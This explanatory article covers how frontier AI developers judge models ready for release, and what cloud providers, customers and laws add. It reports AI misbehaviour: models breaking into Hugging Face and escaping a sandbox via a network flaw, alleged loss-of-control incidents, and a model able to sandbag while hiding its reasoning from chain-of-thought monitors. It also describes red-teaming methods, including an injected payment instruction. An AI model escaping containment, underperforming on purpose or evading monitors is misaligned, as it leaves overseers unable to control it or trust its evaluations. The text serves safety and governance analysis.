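# How frontier AI developers decide a model is ready for release, and what cloud and customer evaluation adds

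## The path of a model from training to an enterprise customer

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose system that is among the most capable of its day. It can usually read and write text and computer code. A handful of laboratories train such models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The laboratory that trains a model is its developer, and it decides whether to release, restrict, delay or withhold the model. A business can then buy access from the developer or through a cloud provider, a company such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud that offers its own or others' models on its platform.

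Suppose an insurer wants an assistant that reads the claim form, photographs and policy wording, drafts a summary for a human claims handler and points out missing documents. The insurer is fictional, but the model and dates below are real. The insurer keeps its data with AWS, so it wants a model on Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service through which customers call models from several developers. It is considering GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026. By then, OpenAI had spent weeks assessing whether Astra was dangerously good at breaking into computers. The insurer still has to find out whether Astra can read the documents in a claim, such as a plumber's invoice.

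### Training and internal use

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine what it produces from a given input. Much of the later training is reinforcement learning: the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. The developer can see everything at this stage, including the weights, the training data and unfinished versions of the model (checkpoints), and can stop the run.

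OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and says that a model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. During research, OpenAI keeps models in sandboxes, which are closed computing environments with few privileges and no live internet connection, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out.

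OpenAI began making decisions about Astra well before release. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, fixed in advance, that triggers required safeguards. Developers publish their thresholds in policies called safety frameworks. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model at the Critical level needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI had paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning for two weeks, was holding back its largest planned run, and kept many Astra workloads on hold until they could meet a tougher security standard.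 Another reason for caution was that OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face, an AI platform, during testing in July.

At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. The company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a similar division of labour in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). One team tests the model, and designated decision-makers choose whether to go ahead and formally accept the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. This separation is meant to keep project pressure away from the testers. But the decision-makers must also balance the organisation's other priorities, so their decision is less protected from commercial pressure than the testing is.

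Employees get a model before customers do. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news summary of the November post, explains that risk rises at this stage because employees can connect the model to the wider internet, Slack, code and internal infrastructure. The summary also reports that OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after a model in training exploited a faulty network setting on 20 September and got limited internet access. OpenAI has also built a "control room" that can cut off a research workload's output within 35 seconds of a stop order.

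Some outside evaluators can now examine models at this stage. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has promised Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire access to such things as checkpoints, source code and training data. OpenAI has also promised Apollo access to some unreleased models. The insurer has to wait for whatever the evaluators publish.

### The vocabulary of testing

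A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, usually focusing on a dangerous ability. One example from the Frontier Model Forum is testing whether a model can help a novice carry out laboratory work that experts consider a bottleneck to making a biological weapon. Testers want to know the model's full ability, so they have to distinguish tasks it cannot do from tasks it refuses to do.

A safeguard test checks whether a determined user can get past the measures that lower the chance of harm from a model, such as refusal training, misuse filters, monitoring and access limits. A capability test can't replace it, or the reverse, because how capable a model is doesn't determine how well guarded it is.

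A benchmark is a standardised, scored test for comparing models with each other and over time. Developers can run a set of automated benchmarks within days. For the insurer, though, a good score in biology or mathematics is weak evidence that a model will handle water-damage claims well.

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* lists misleading instructions, role-playing and repeated questioning among the methods. It also retells an example from Anthropic's research, in which a user gradually passes off a romance scam as help for a widowed relative who wants a financially secure partner. Each question may look harmless, so the tester has to judge the whole conversation. A red-teamer working on the claims assistant might hide an instruction to approve payment in the small print of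 a repair bill.

Each of these results applies to one model version, meaning a particular set of weights and the safeguards the developer ships with it. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra are different versions, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra but held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Sometimes only the safeguards differ between versions. Amazon (2026) describes a Bedrock offering, Daybreak Blue, which is the existing model GPT-5.6 Sol with safeguards adjusted for defensive security work. A safeguard test of ordinary Sol would not establish much about Daybreak Blue's safeguards.

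### Restricted release and general availability

A developer can give a model a restricted release after its own staff have used it and before the public can. It may share the model with red-teamers, give trusted partners early access or cap how much anyone can use it. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers may allow this limited use while they finish their evaluations if early results point to minimal risk. A company in a preview may therefore be using a model that the developer is still evaluating. The company sees the model's outputs but has no access to its weights.

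Astra's restricted stage was short. Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI gave some cybersecurity customers access on 3 September, with other paying customers to follow, but excluded users on the free tier and the cheapest plan. Five days later, Amazon announced general availability on Bedrock, the stage at which any eligible customer can use a model. The insurer could first have called Astra there that day.

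The US government also had a say in the release of GPT-5.6. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the model to vetted partners at the government's request, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*. An executive order that month had created a voluntary scheme under which developers offer models to the government for up to 30 days before trusted partners get them. The scheme may not be fully voluntary in practice. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval* cites a report by The Information that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff the government would approve access customer by customer. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* that the preview reached about 20 partners before the Commerce Department cleared a wide release.

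General availability can also end. The Decoder reports that the US government forced Anthropic to take its model Fable offline after release, although officials had reportedly raised no objection beforehand. The Straits Times describes the order more narrowly, as a suspension of access for foreign nationals. On either account, an insurer outside the United States that had built its assistant on Fable would probably have suddenly lost access to the model, even if the assistant handled claims well.

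### Listing on a cloud platform

A model can be missing from a platform for reasons unrelated to safety. OpenAI's models reached Bedrock in limited preview in April 2026, one day after Microsoft and OpenAI ended Azure's exclusive distribution rights, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI lands on AWS one day after Microsoft deal restructuring*.

A cloud provider can list a model very quickly once the contracts allow it. Stan reported the government's clearance of GPT-5.6 on 8 July, and Amazon made the model generally available on Bedrock on 9 July, with a notice about price, speed and data handling. If AWS did its own substantial review, it must have started during the preview.

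How much a cloud provider checks a model can depend on who sells it. Microsoft says it has evaluated the models it sells directly on Azure and that they go through an internal review. Partner and community models make up the vast majority of the catalogue of more than 1,900, and their providers typically validate them. Anthropic's Claude models are in this group, so an insurer that chose Claude on Azure would be relying mostly on Anthropic's judgement.

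When a customer uses what Microsoft calls a serverless deployment, the model runs on infrastructure that Microsoft manages, but running a model does not by itself give a cloud provider permission to study its weights or test unreleased versions. Similarly, Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership* (2026) announces that regulated companies can run Claude inside their own data centres, but hosting the hardware does not by itself let them read the weights.

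A cloud provider can decline to list a model, add filters to one it lists, or retire an old one. Microsoft applies content filters to serverless language models by default, but customers can switch them off. Some of the developer's access limits also apply on the cloud platform. In December, OpenAI (2026) made GPT-6 Cyber available on Bedrock only to eligible AWS customers.

Amazon also says that customers can use Astra without sharing their data with OpenAI. This is a strong reason for an insurer with medical reports in its files to buy through the cloud. But OpenAI may then never learn about the assistant's mistakes unless the insurer reports them.

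### Inside the insurer's application

The insurer now writes the assistant's instructions, chooses which files the assistant can open, and decides whether a human must approve every payment. Microsoft leaves customers responsible for obeying the law, reading the model's documentation, choosing a suitable model, and adding appropriate safeguards. The insurer sees outputs and published documents. It can switch the assistant off, narrow its job, or go back to an older version if the cloud provider has not retired it.

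Microsoft lets customers turn on automatic updates for some models. An insurer that does so may be running a different version in March from the one it tested in October.

### Three meanings of "ready"

People who call a model ready may mean that it is safe enough to release, that it is better than the model it replaces, or that it does a particular customer's job. A model can meet one of these standards and fail another. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra to give itself more time to meet its safety standards, and a higher benchmark score would not have changed that. A new version can also be safe, and better on average, but misread an insurer's handwritten dates that the previous model read correctly. This is a regression, a task that the previous model did correctly and the new one gets wrong. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tracking a fixed set of tests across model generations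 to catch regressions on problems the company already knows about, which are very unlikely to include the insurer's dates.

| | Safe enough to exist in public? | Better than the model it replaces? | Does this customer's job? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Decides, with sight of weights, unreleased versions and test results; can delay, restrict or withhold | Compares versions on benchmarks and its own tests | Lacks the customer's files and pass marks |
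| Cloud provider | Can refuse to list; on Azure, Microsoft reviews the models it sells and typically leaves partner models to their providers | May publish benchmark comparisons, as Microsoft does for some models | May supply tools for testing on the customer's data; the customer sets the pass mark |
| Customer | Reads the published documents; can decline to buy | Can run old and new versions on the same cases | Decides, from outputs on its own work; can limit the use or stop it |

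### The kinds of evidence

Developers set out what they intend to do in written policies, and those intentions change. The Free Press Journal reported that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, just as its models approached or crossed the framework's thresholds.

A developer publishes a system card with a model to report its tests, safeguards and known problems. The card is closer to what actually happened, but the developer chose the tests and wrote them up. Kumari found in November 2026 that much of the testing still takes place inside the companies. Outside assessors help, with whatever access the developer grants them.

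No matter who runs the tests, they can't cover every situation a model will meet. A model may also recognize that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. OpenAI found that models with high rates of "metagaming" (roughly, reasoning about the test itself) respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases. This is surprising because one would expect models to behave better when they know they are being tested. Models that did better on the test still tended to do better in real use, so the test seems useful for ranking models but much less useful for predicting how often one will misbehave.

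A cloud provider's catalogue page describes how the provider treats a class of models, so it gives little evidence about the specific model the insurer wants. The insurer can test that model itself on a few hundred old claims. This would show whether the model can read invoices, but would very likely miss a failure that occurs once in ten thousand claims.

Publicly known incidents are evidence of real failures, but they are a biased sample because they include only those that somebody noticed and disclosed. In a lawsuit that ITPro describes, California's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents at OpenAI that showed a "loss of control". If the allegation is even roughly right, a count based on the summer's headlines would have been far too low.

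## What developers' written policies require before release

A safety framework sets out in advance which test results should hold up a release, and who can let the release go ahead anyway. OpenAI's main one is the Preparedness Framework, whose latest published version dates from 15 April 2025. It covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Everyday errors, such as misreading invoices, fall well below that threshold even if they are widespread.

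### How OpenAI gets from a test result to a release

OpenAI tracks three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To be tracked, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do with 2021 tools, and either immediate or impossible to undo. Persuasion didn't meet these criteria, so OpenAI removed it from the framework and now handles it through usage rules and misuse investigations (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025).

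OpenAI sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in each category. A High model makes an existing route to severe harm significantly easier, while a Critical model opens an unprecedented one. In biology, a High model gives someone with a basic technical background meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, and a Critical model might help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. In cybersecurity, a High model might automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target, and a Critical model might find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help. In self-improvement, a High model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. One sign of a Critical model is a model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained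 for several months.

OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before the external release of any model it rates High in biology or cybersecurity. If it rates a model Critical, it promises to halt further development until it has specified which safeguards and security controls would be sufficient.

The procedure covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release. It also covers big changes to how people can use an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it (train it further on their own data), and small updates that prove unexpectedly capable. Smaller models derived from one below the High threshold ordinarily need no new safeguards. OpenAI also expects to reuse most safeguards from one release to the next, so the model the insurer calls may depend largely on safety work OpenAI did for an earlier one.

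OpenAI's testers run automated evaluations and put the results in a Capabilities Report. Each evaluation has an indicative threshold, a score set in advance at which the model may have reached High or Critical capability. The Safety Advisory Group reads the report and can decide that the model has reached one of those levels, decide that it hasn't, or ask for a "deep dive", which might include expert red-teaming or laboratory studies. The scores don't bind the group, which makes what OpenAI calls a holistic judgement and also considers factors such as how robust the evaluation was. This flexibility lets the group treat a model as dangerous before the scores prove it, but the group could also use it to dismiss an inconvenient score.

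If the model has crossed a threshold, OpenAI writes a Safeguards Report. Staff list the ways this release could lead to severe harm, match each one to the safeguards that should stop it, describe how well those safeguards work, and assess the remaining risk. OpenAI can argue that malicious users won't get dangerous help from the model, that monitoring would catch them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. For the risk that the model is misaligned, meaning it acts against its developer's intentions, OpenAI can argue that the model can't act alone, reliably follows instructions, or lacks the permissions to do damage. OpenAI needs at least one such argument for each plausible route to harm that it knows about.

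The Safety Advisory Group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and suggest better ones or a different kind of release. OpenAI wants the group's recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

The group has no further powers. The chief executive, or a designee, makes the final decision and accepts the residual risk. Leadership also appoints the group's members and chair, and can decide without the group's participation. OpenAI specifies that the group can't "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review decisions, which the board can reverse. But the committee doesn't have to approve a release beforehand, so the board could reverse a decision after customers have the model.

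For a major release, OpenAI commits to publishing the scope of its testing, the capability results in each category and its reasons for releasing the model. For a model past the High threshold, it adds information about the safeguards. It may redact any of this to protect safety or intellectual property.

### The rewrite, and the documents around it

When OpenAI wrote the April 2025 version of its framework, it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it got one. It had not done so when *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) designated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity under that version and described the required safeguards in the post itself. OpenAI had announced a rewrite two weeks earlier. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the new version should combine the safeguards for training and deployment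 and take better account of the environments in which models operate. No new version seems to have appeared by early December, so readers have to piece together OpenAI's current policy from several documents.

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its legal obligations in California and the European Union. When OpenAI (2026) announced it on 28 May, the company said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach. The governance framework sets a much lower threshold for a disaster than the Preparedness Framework does, counting a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

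The governance framework also has four risk categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Harmful manipulation brings back the persuasion category under a new name, although OpenAI calls its approach to it exploratory and has set no tiers for it. In cybersecurity and biology, Tiers 2 and 3 are worded almost identically to the High and Critical thresholds.

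OpenAI must explain in writing why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. It has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold without direct evidence, because it couldn't rule this out. For its most capable models, OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the report behind the decision. It can skip an update if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if a more capable model is less than a month away, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU's rules.

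On 28 September, OpenAI published guidelines for training runs, which come long before a release decision. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that OpenAI recommends having several senior managers, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the safety argument for a run, and giving each of them the power to veto it. The managers responsible for the run should also answer for its safety in their performance reviews, and a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. OpenAI had started to put these recommendations into practice. If it implements them fully, people inside the company will be able to stop a training run more easily than a release, because the Preparedness Framework gives one person the final decision on releases.

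The safety reviews in OpenAI's November post rely on different protections at each stage. During training, when OpenAI is least sure how a model will behave, it depends mostly on sandboxes and monitoring. Once the model has wider access, its own good behaviour and the controls built into the product matter more. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review the determinations, which is looser wording than in the older Preparedness Framework, where the group reviews every covered deployment.

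### The other developers

The developers have drawn on each other's policies. OpenAI says its paired reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's policy, and that Meta's framework partly informed OpenAI's own criteria for choosing risks. Agreement among the policies is therefore weaker evidence than if each company had reached the same answer independently.

The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy tied stronger safeguards to capability thresholds, and the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the release decision. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison of the 2025 policies, notes that high-risk cases went up to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's directors. Anthropic replaced this policy with version 3.0 in February 2026. The new version centres on Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which describe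 planned safety work, and Risk Reports, which assess the risks of Anthropic's models. It also drops an important pledge about pausing, which matters for the argument about rivals below.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses Critical Capability Levels, with "alert thresholds" that mark when a model may be getting close to one. In 2025, a model that reached an alert threshold needed a response plan, which "appropriate corporate governance bodies" had to approve. Google DeepMind gave three councils as examples. An outsider can't tell from this which council would decide about a particular model, or what happens if two disagree.

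Under Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, staff first describe a possible catastrophe, then judge how much the model would help someone cause it. If the model would uniquely enable the catastrophe and Meta can't mitigate the risk, Meta stops development. If the model would only help significantly, Meta delays release until it has reduced the risk. xAI's policy of August 2025 is unusual because it sets pass marks, which are covered further in the discussion of numerical limits.

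| | What triggers safeguards | Who signs | Who can overrule | What the developer publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, release (2025 framework) | High or Critical capability | Chief executive or a designee, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice | The board | Test scope, results and reasons; safeguards if past High; may redact |
| OpenAI, training run (September 2026 guidelines) | A frontier reinforcement-learning run | Several senior managers | Any one of them can veto | General guidelines |
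| Anthropic (2025 policy, since replaced) | Capability thresholds | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | High-risk cases go to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Summaries of its capability and safeguard reports; Risk Reports since version 3.0 |
| Google DeepMind (2025 framework) | Alert thresholds and Critical Capability Levels | A governance body, such as the AGI Safety Council | No higher body named | Model cards and reports under the framework |

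### Why there is usually no number

All these procedures end in a judgement about residual risk, meaning how likely and how bad severe harm would still be with the safeguards in place. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group assesses whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The governance framework uses the phrase "acceptable levels". Neither gives a probability of harm above which a model must not be released. The figure of 50 deaths or $1 billion sets how large an event must be to count, but does not set how large a chance of such an event OpenAI would accept.

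A developer can't calculate residual risk from a safeguard's test results alone, even though insurers routinely estimate the risk of rare disasters. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a safeguard stops 99 out of 100 serious attempts to get help with a weapon. If 10 people a year make such an attempt, one gets through every ten years on average. If 1,000 people try, ten get through every year. The residual risk differs by a factor of 100, although the test result is the same. The developer would also have to know how often a successful attempt leads to an actual attack.

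OpenAI tracks only risks that are "net new", so there is little history from which to estimate them, as an insurer would from past claims. It also treats its capability tests as a lower bound on what the model can do, since someone may later find a better way to use it. Any estimate of total risk would therefore have an error of unknown size.

Under its framework, OpenAI is supposed to choose a way to measure how well each safeguard works and a level it has to reach, but the framework doesn't include those levels. xAI published some of its pass marks in 2025. Its release criteria included answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries and giving dishonest answers less than half the time on one honesty benchmark. Pass marks like these have the advantage that outsiders can check them. But they only limit test scores, and a precise limit can still be undemanding, as the one for honesty is.

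Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, makes a related complaint that the first version of Anthropic's policy set specific quantitative thresholds without rigorous justification. Adding a number therefore wouldn't by itself fix much. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defends the vagueness for now, because the kind of research that mature industries rely on could take decades. He compares these commitments to an early product that a company releases and then improves as it finds faults. He suggests that critics look at how often companies revise their policies and whether they resolve the open questions they list.

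By that standard, OpenAI's record in 2026 is mixed. It published new guidelines and changed its practice several times within a few months. But in April 2025 it had identified a gap in its main framework about what a Critical model requires, and it had not closed that gap when the first Critical model arrived.

I think the missing number matters most in a close case. Two honest people could agree about every fact in a Safeguards Report and still disagree about whether to release the model, and nothing in the policy would show that either was wrong.

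### What a safety case would add

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* uses "safe enough" to mean that the system doesn't pose an unacceptable risk.

A developer claiming that a model won't help a novice make a biological weapon might break the claim into three parts: the model refuses such requests, monitoring catches people who get past the refusals, and banned users can't easily return under another name. Each part then needs evidence, such as red-teaming results for the refusals and response times for the monitoring. This structure makes it easier to find weak points that a list of good test scores could hide. If the red-teamers worked only in English, for instance, the evidence for the first part is incomplete, and a reader can ask whether the other two parts are strong enough to make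 up for it.

OpenAI's Safeguards Report already has some of this structure, because staff have to link particular safeguards to each route to harm. A full safety case would also have to show that the list of routes is reasonably complete and state every assumption. Anthropic's 2025 policy similarly required, for certain advanced models, an "affirmative case" that identifies the main risks from a model with misaligned goals and explains how Anthropic has reduced them to acceptable levels.

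OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". OpenAI believes developers should be required to write structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run, but doubts that these can yet be as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unprecedented complexity. I find this doubt reasonable. Engineers can use a wing's behavior under load to argue how it will behave in a storm, but nobody has a comparable theory of why a model refuses a request. Writing a safety case would show that this theory is missing but would not provide it.

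Someone would also still have to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

### The developer judges itself

The developer writes the policy, chooses the tests, judges the results and earns money from the release. In Business Standard's *AGI safety paradox*, Ashootosh Chand, a partner at the consultancy Grant Thornton Bharat, considers it reasonable for developers to run internal safety evaluations because they are often best placed to understand how their models can fail. But he sees an inherent tension when the same organisation creates a technology and certifies its safety. Kasirzadeh is particularly concerned about false negatives, where a developer wrongly places a model below a threshold. The developer then doesn't apply the stronger safeguards, and the policy has no good way of holding it accountable for the mistake.

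OpenAI separates its testers from its decision-makers, but this offers little protection if the pressure to release comes from the chief executive, who makes the final decision and whose leadership team appoints the Safety Advisory Group. The board committee is the only internal check above the chief executive, and it relies on the information that leadership and staff give it.

The part of OpenAI that supplies the evidence has also changed. Its Preparedness team assessed catastrophic risks from models and designed ways to contain them. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the team at the end of July, a few weeks after its models attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI denies the report, which the Financial Times has not withdrawn. A spokesperson said the company had "not disbanded the Preparedness team",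 and that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

In both accounts, senior staff are in charge of separate subjects. The accounts differ on whether this arrangement is still a team. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run Preparedness since February, moved to work on self-improving AI.

A decent argument for the new arrangement is that risk specialists who sit near the engineers may learn more than a central team does, and the engineers may find their warnings harder to ignore. OpenAI also slowed work on Astra in August, after the change, so it can clearly still hold a model back. But TNW points out that no single team now oversees all the risks, and some dangers involve more than one risk area. The Preparedness Framework warns that a model that is good at hacking and can act for long periods could disable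 the controls OpenAI relies on for every other risk. Somebody has to assess that combination, and on OpenAI's account it would presumably be Jain.

Giving outside evaluators access is a better response to the criticism that developers judge their own models. Apollo, one of the four evaluators that signed agreements with OpenAI in November, will have six people inside the company for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement falls short of Sam Altman's September pledge to give evaluators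 the same access as employees.

These first assessments focus on training and internal use. None of the four evaluators can block a release, though their reports may embarrass OpenAI into making better decisions.

### If a rival releases first

OpenAI's framework allows the company to lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. The argument for such a clause is that once a dangerous ability is available to everyone, withholding a second model with the same ability protects few people and penalizes the more careful developer.

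To make this change, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the rival's release has happened, judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and acknowledge the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim.

Public acknowledgement is the strongest of these conditions, because outsiders would at least know that OpenAI had reduced its safeguards. The last condition, that OpenAI remain more protective than the rival, is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI could cut its safeguards drastically and still meet it if the rival had almost none. Two developers with the same clause could also take turns reducing safeguards. Each release would raise the background risk a little, making the other developer's next step look small by comparison. The condition about overall risk should prevent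 this, but only if someone measures the increase from the start of the sequence rather than from the latest step.

Whenever OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges a model's safeguards, it takes into account the baseline risk from other companies' models. The conditions on lowering requirements don't obviously apply to that part of the judgement, so a rival's release could make the group more willing to accept a borderline case without OpenAI announcing a change.

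Anthropic went further in version 3.0 of its policy. In its earlier policy, it pledged to pause if safeguards were inadequate. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three early policies and listed conditions for halting development among their shared elements. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is more candid than a promise the company might not keep, but it is harder for outsiders to hold the company to, because a developer in a close race could almost always say that it lacks a significant lead.

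InfoCom, a Greek technology outlet, reported on 1 December 2026 that Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had proposed shared safety standards. Every company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models passed an agreed capability limit, so that more careful companies wouldn't fall behind. OpenAI cited its own pause in training, which it said had put it at a competitive disadvantage. It said it had paused without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

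The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits, and measuring them is also a problem. OpenAI favours a metric based largely on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the metric's values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss the improvement from step-by-step reasoning. Without a measure that both sides accept, a developer can't easily show that a rival has crossed the limit or that its own model hasn't.

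### What the law requires

Some of what used to be voluntary is now law. In the European Union, the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The developer of a model with systemic risk, roughly one capable enough to cause large-scale harm, must evaluate it, test it adversarially, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

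The EU AI Act comes with a Code of Practice that developers can sign to show that they comply. Signatories write a safety framework and give the EU's AI Office a report on each covered model before putting it on the European market. Meta declined to sign in July 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but the Act still binds both companies. OpenAI's Irish subsidiary is responsible for OpenAI's compliance, and the subsidiary's board oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. This adds a second board to the release procedure, though OpenAI's governance framework doesn't specify what happens if the two boards disagree.

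California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and explain how they assess catastrophic risk. They must also publish a transparency report before or when they release a new frontier model, so an insurer can count on having the report on release day but not earlier. The report must summarise the risk assessment and describe how far outside evaluators took part.

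SB 53 also allows California to fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own published framework. OpenAI has designated the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under SB 53 and describes the Preparedness Framework as covering practices that go beyond the law. The promise to halt development of a Critical model and the conditions for relaxing safeguards after a rival's release are in the Preparedness Framework, so California would probably find them harder to enforce.

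New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will likewise require large developers to publish a safety framework, and it gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois has also passed legislation, SB 315.

Neither the EU nor California requires developers to get a regulator's approval before releasing a model. Developers in both places must assess the risk, record their reasoning and face the consequences if the record turns out to be false, but they still decide whether to release the model.

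## The tests developers run before release

When a developer records its reasons for a release, most of the evidence comes from its own tests. The developer tests whether the model can do something dangerous, whether the safeguards hold, whether the model stays within what people have asked and allowed it to do (its alignment), and whether it is more useful than the previous model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on safety evaluations describes the science of measuring AI safety as still relatively immature.

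### Dangerous capability

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which the company released on 22 September, includes a test in which the model plans and runs a simulated covert influence operation. Anthropic scores how effective the operation is. It tested a "helpful-only" variant, which has reduced safety training. This variant did better than Claude Opus 5 and slightly worse than Claude Mythos 5.1, another Anthropic model. The card's executive summary gives only this ranking, without scores or the number of runs.

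Anthropic used the variant because a model that refuses to run a propaganda campaign may still be able to run one. Testers try to get a model's best performance, which they call elicitation, so that they don't underestimate its ability. Besides reducing refusals, they can give the model better tools, more computing time or more attempts. A model that breaks into a test system on 10% of attempts will succeed at least once in ten independent attempts about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). An attacker can usually tell whether a break-in worked and try again if it didn't, so 65% is closer to the real danger than 10%.

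Testers can't be sure they have found a model's best performance, and the model might hide it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that Astra could sandbag, or deliberately underperform in tests, without its monitors noticing. The monitors read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Astra was better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling what it wrote there and less likely to include anything incriminating.

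OpenAI got these results largely by telling the model to evade the monitors, so they don't show that Astra hides its abilities on its own initiative. They do make a low score weaker evidence than a high one. A model could, in principle, pretend to lack skill in biology, but Astra could hardly have faked the hacking skill that led OpenAI to rate it Critical in cybersecurity.

Developers also have to draw a conclusion from the scores. Anthropic distinguishes between models that can help make known chemical or biological weapons (CB-1) and models that can help make novel ones (CB-2). It treated Opus 5.5 as CB-1 because the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had ruled out CB-2 for Mythos 5.1. Relying on the earlier assessment saves work, but if Anthropic was wrong about Mythos 5.1, it is probably wrong about Opus 5.5 too. Modest differences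 can also add up to a large one over several releases, and developers may miss it unless they occasionally compare the newest model with a much older one.

For AI research, Anthropic used a more concrete criterion, which was whether AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of AI development. Anthropic's internal measures didn't show such a doubling. Two months later, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High in self-improvement, the first of its public models to get that rating, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). The companies set their thresholds differently, so the two results don't show that OpenAI's model is better at AI research.

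### Safeguards, switched on and switched off

A jailbreak is a prompt or series of prompts that gets a model to help with something it should refuse. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers static jailbreak tests and tests that run over several turns of a conversation. OpenAI tried jailbreaks from earlier testing periods on Astra to check that they no longer worked, then used its latest automated attackers to look for new ones. It concluded that Astra was significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol. The results from the new attacks matter more, because a developer has had time to train its model against the old ones.

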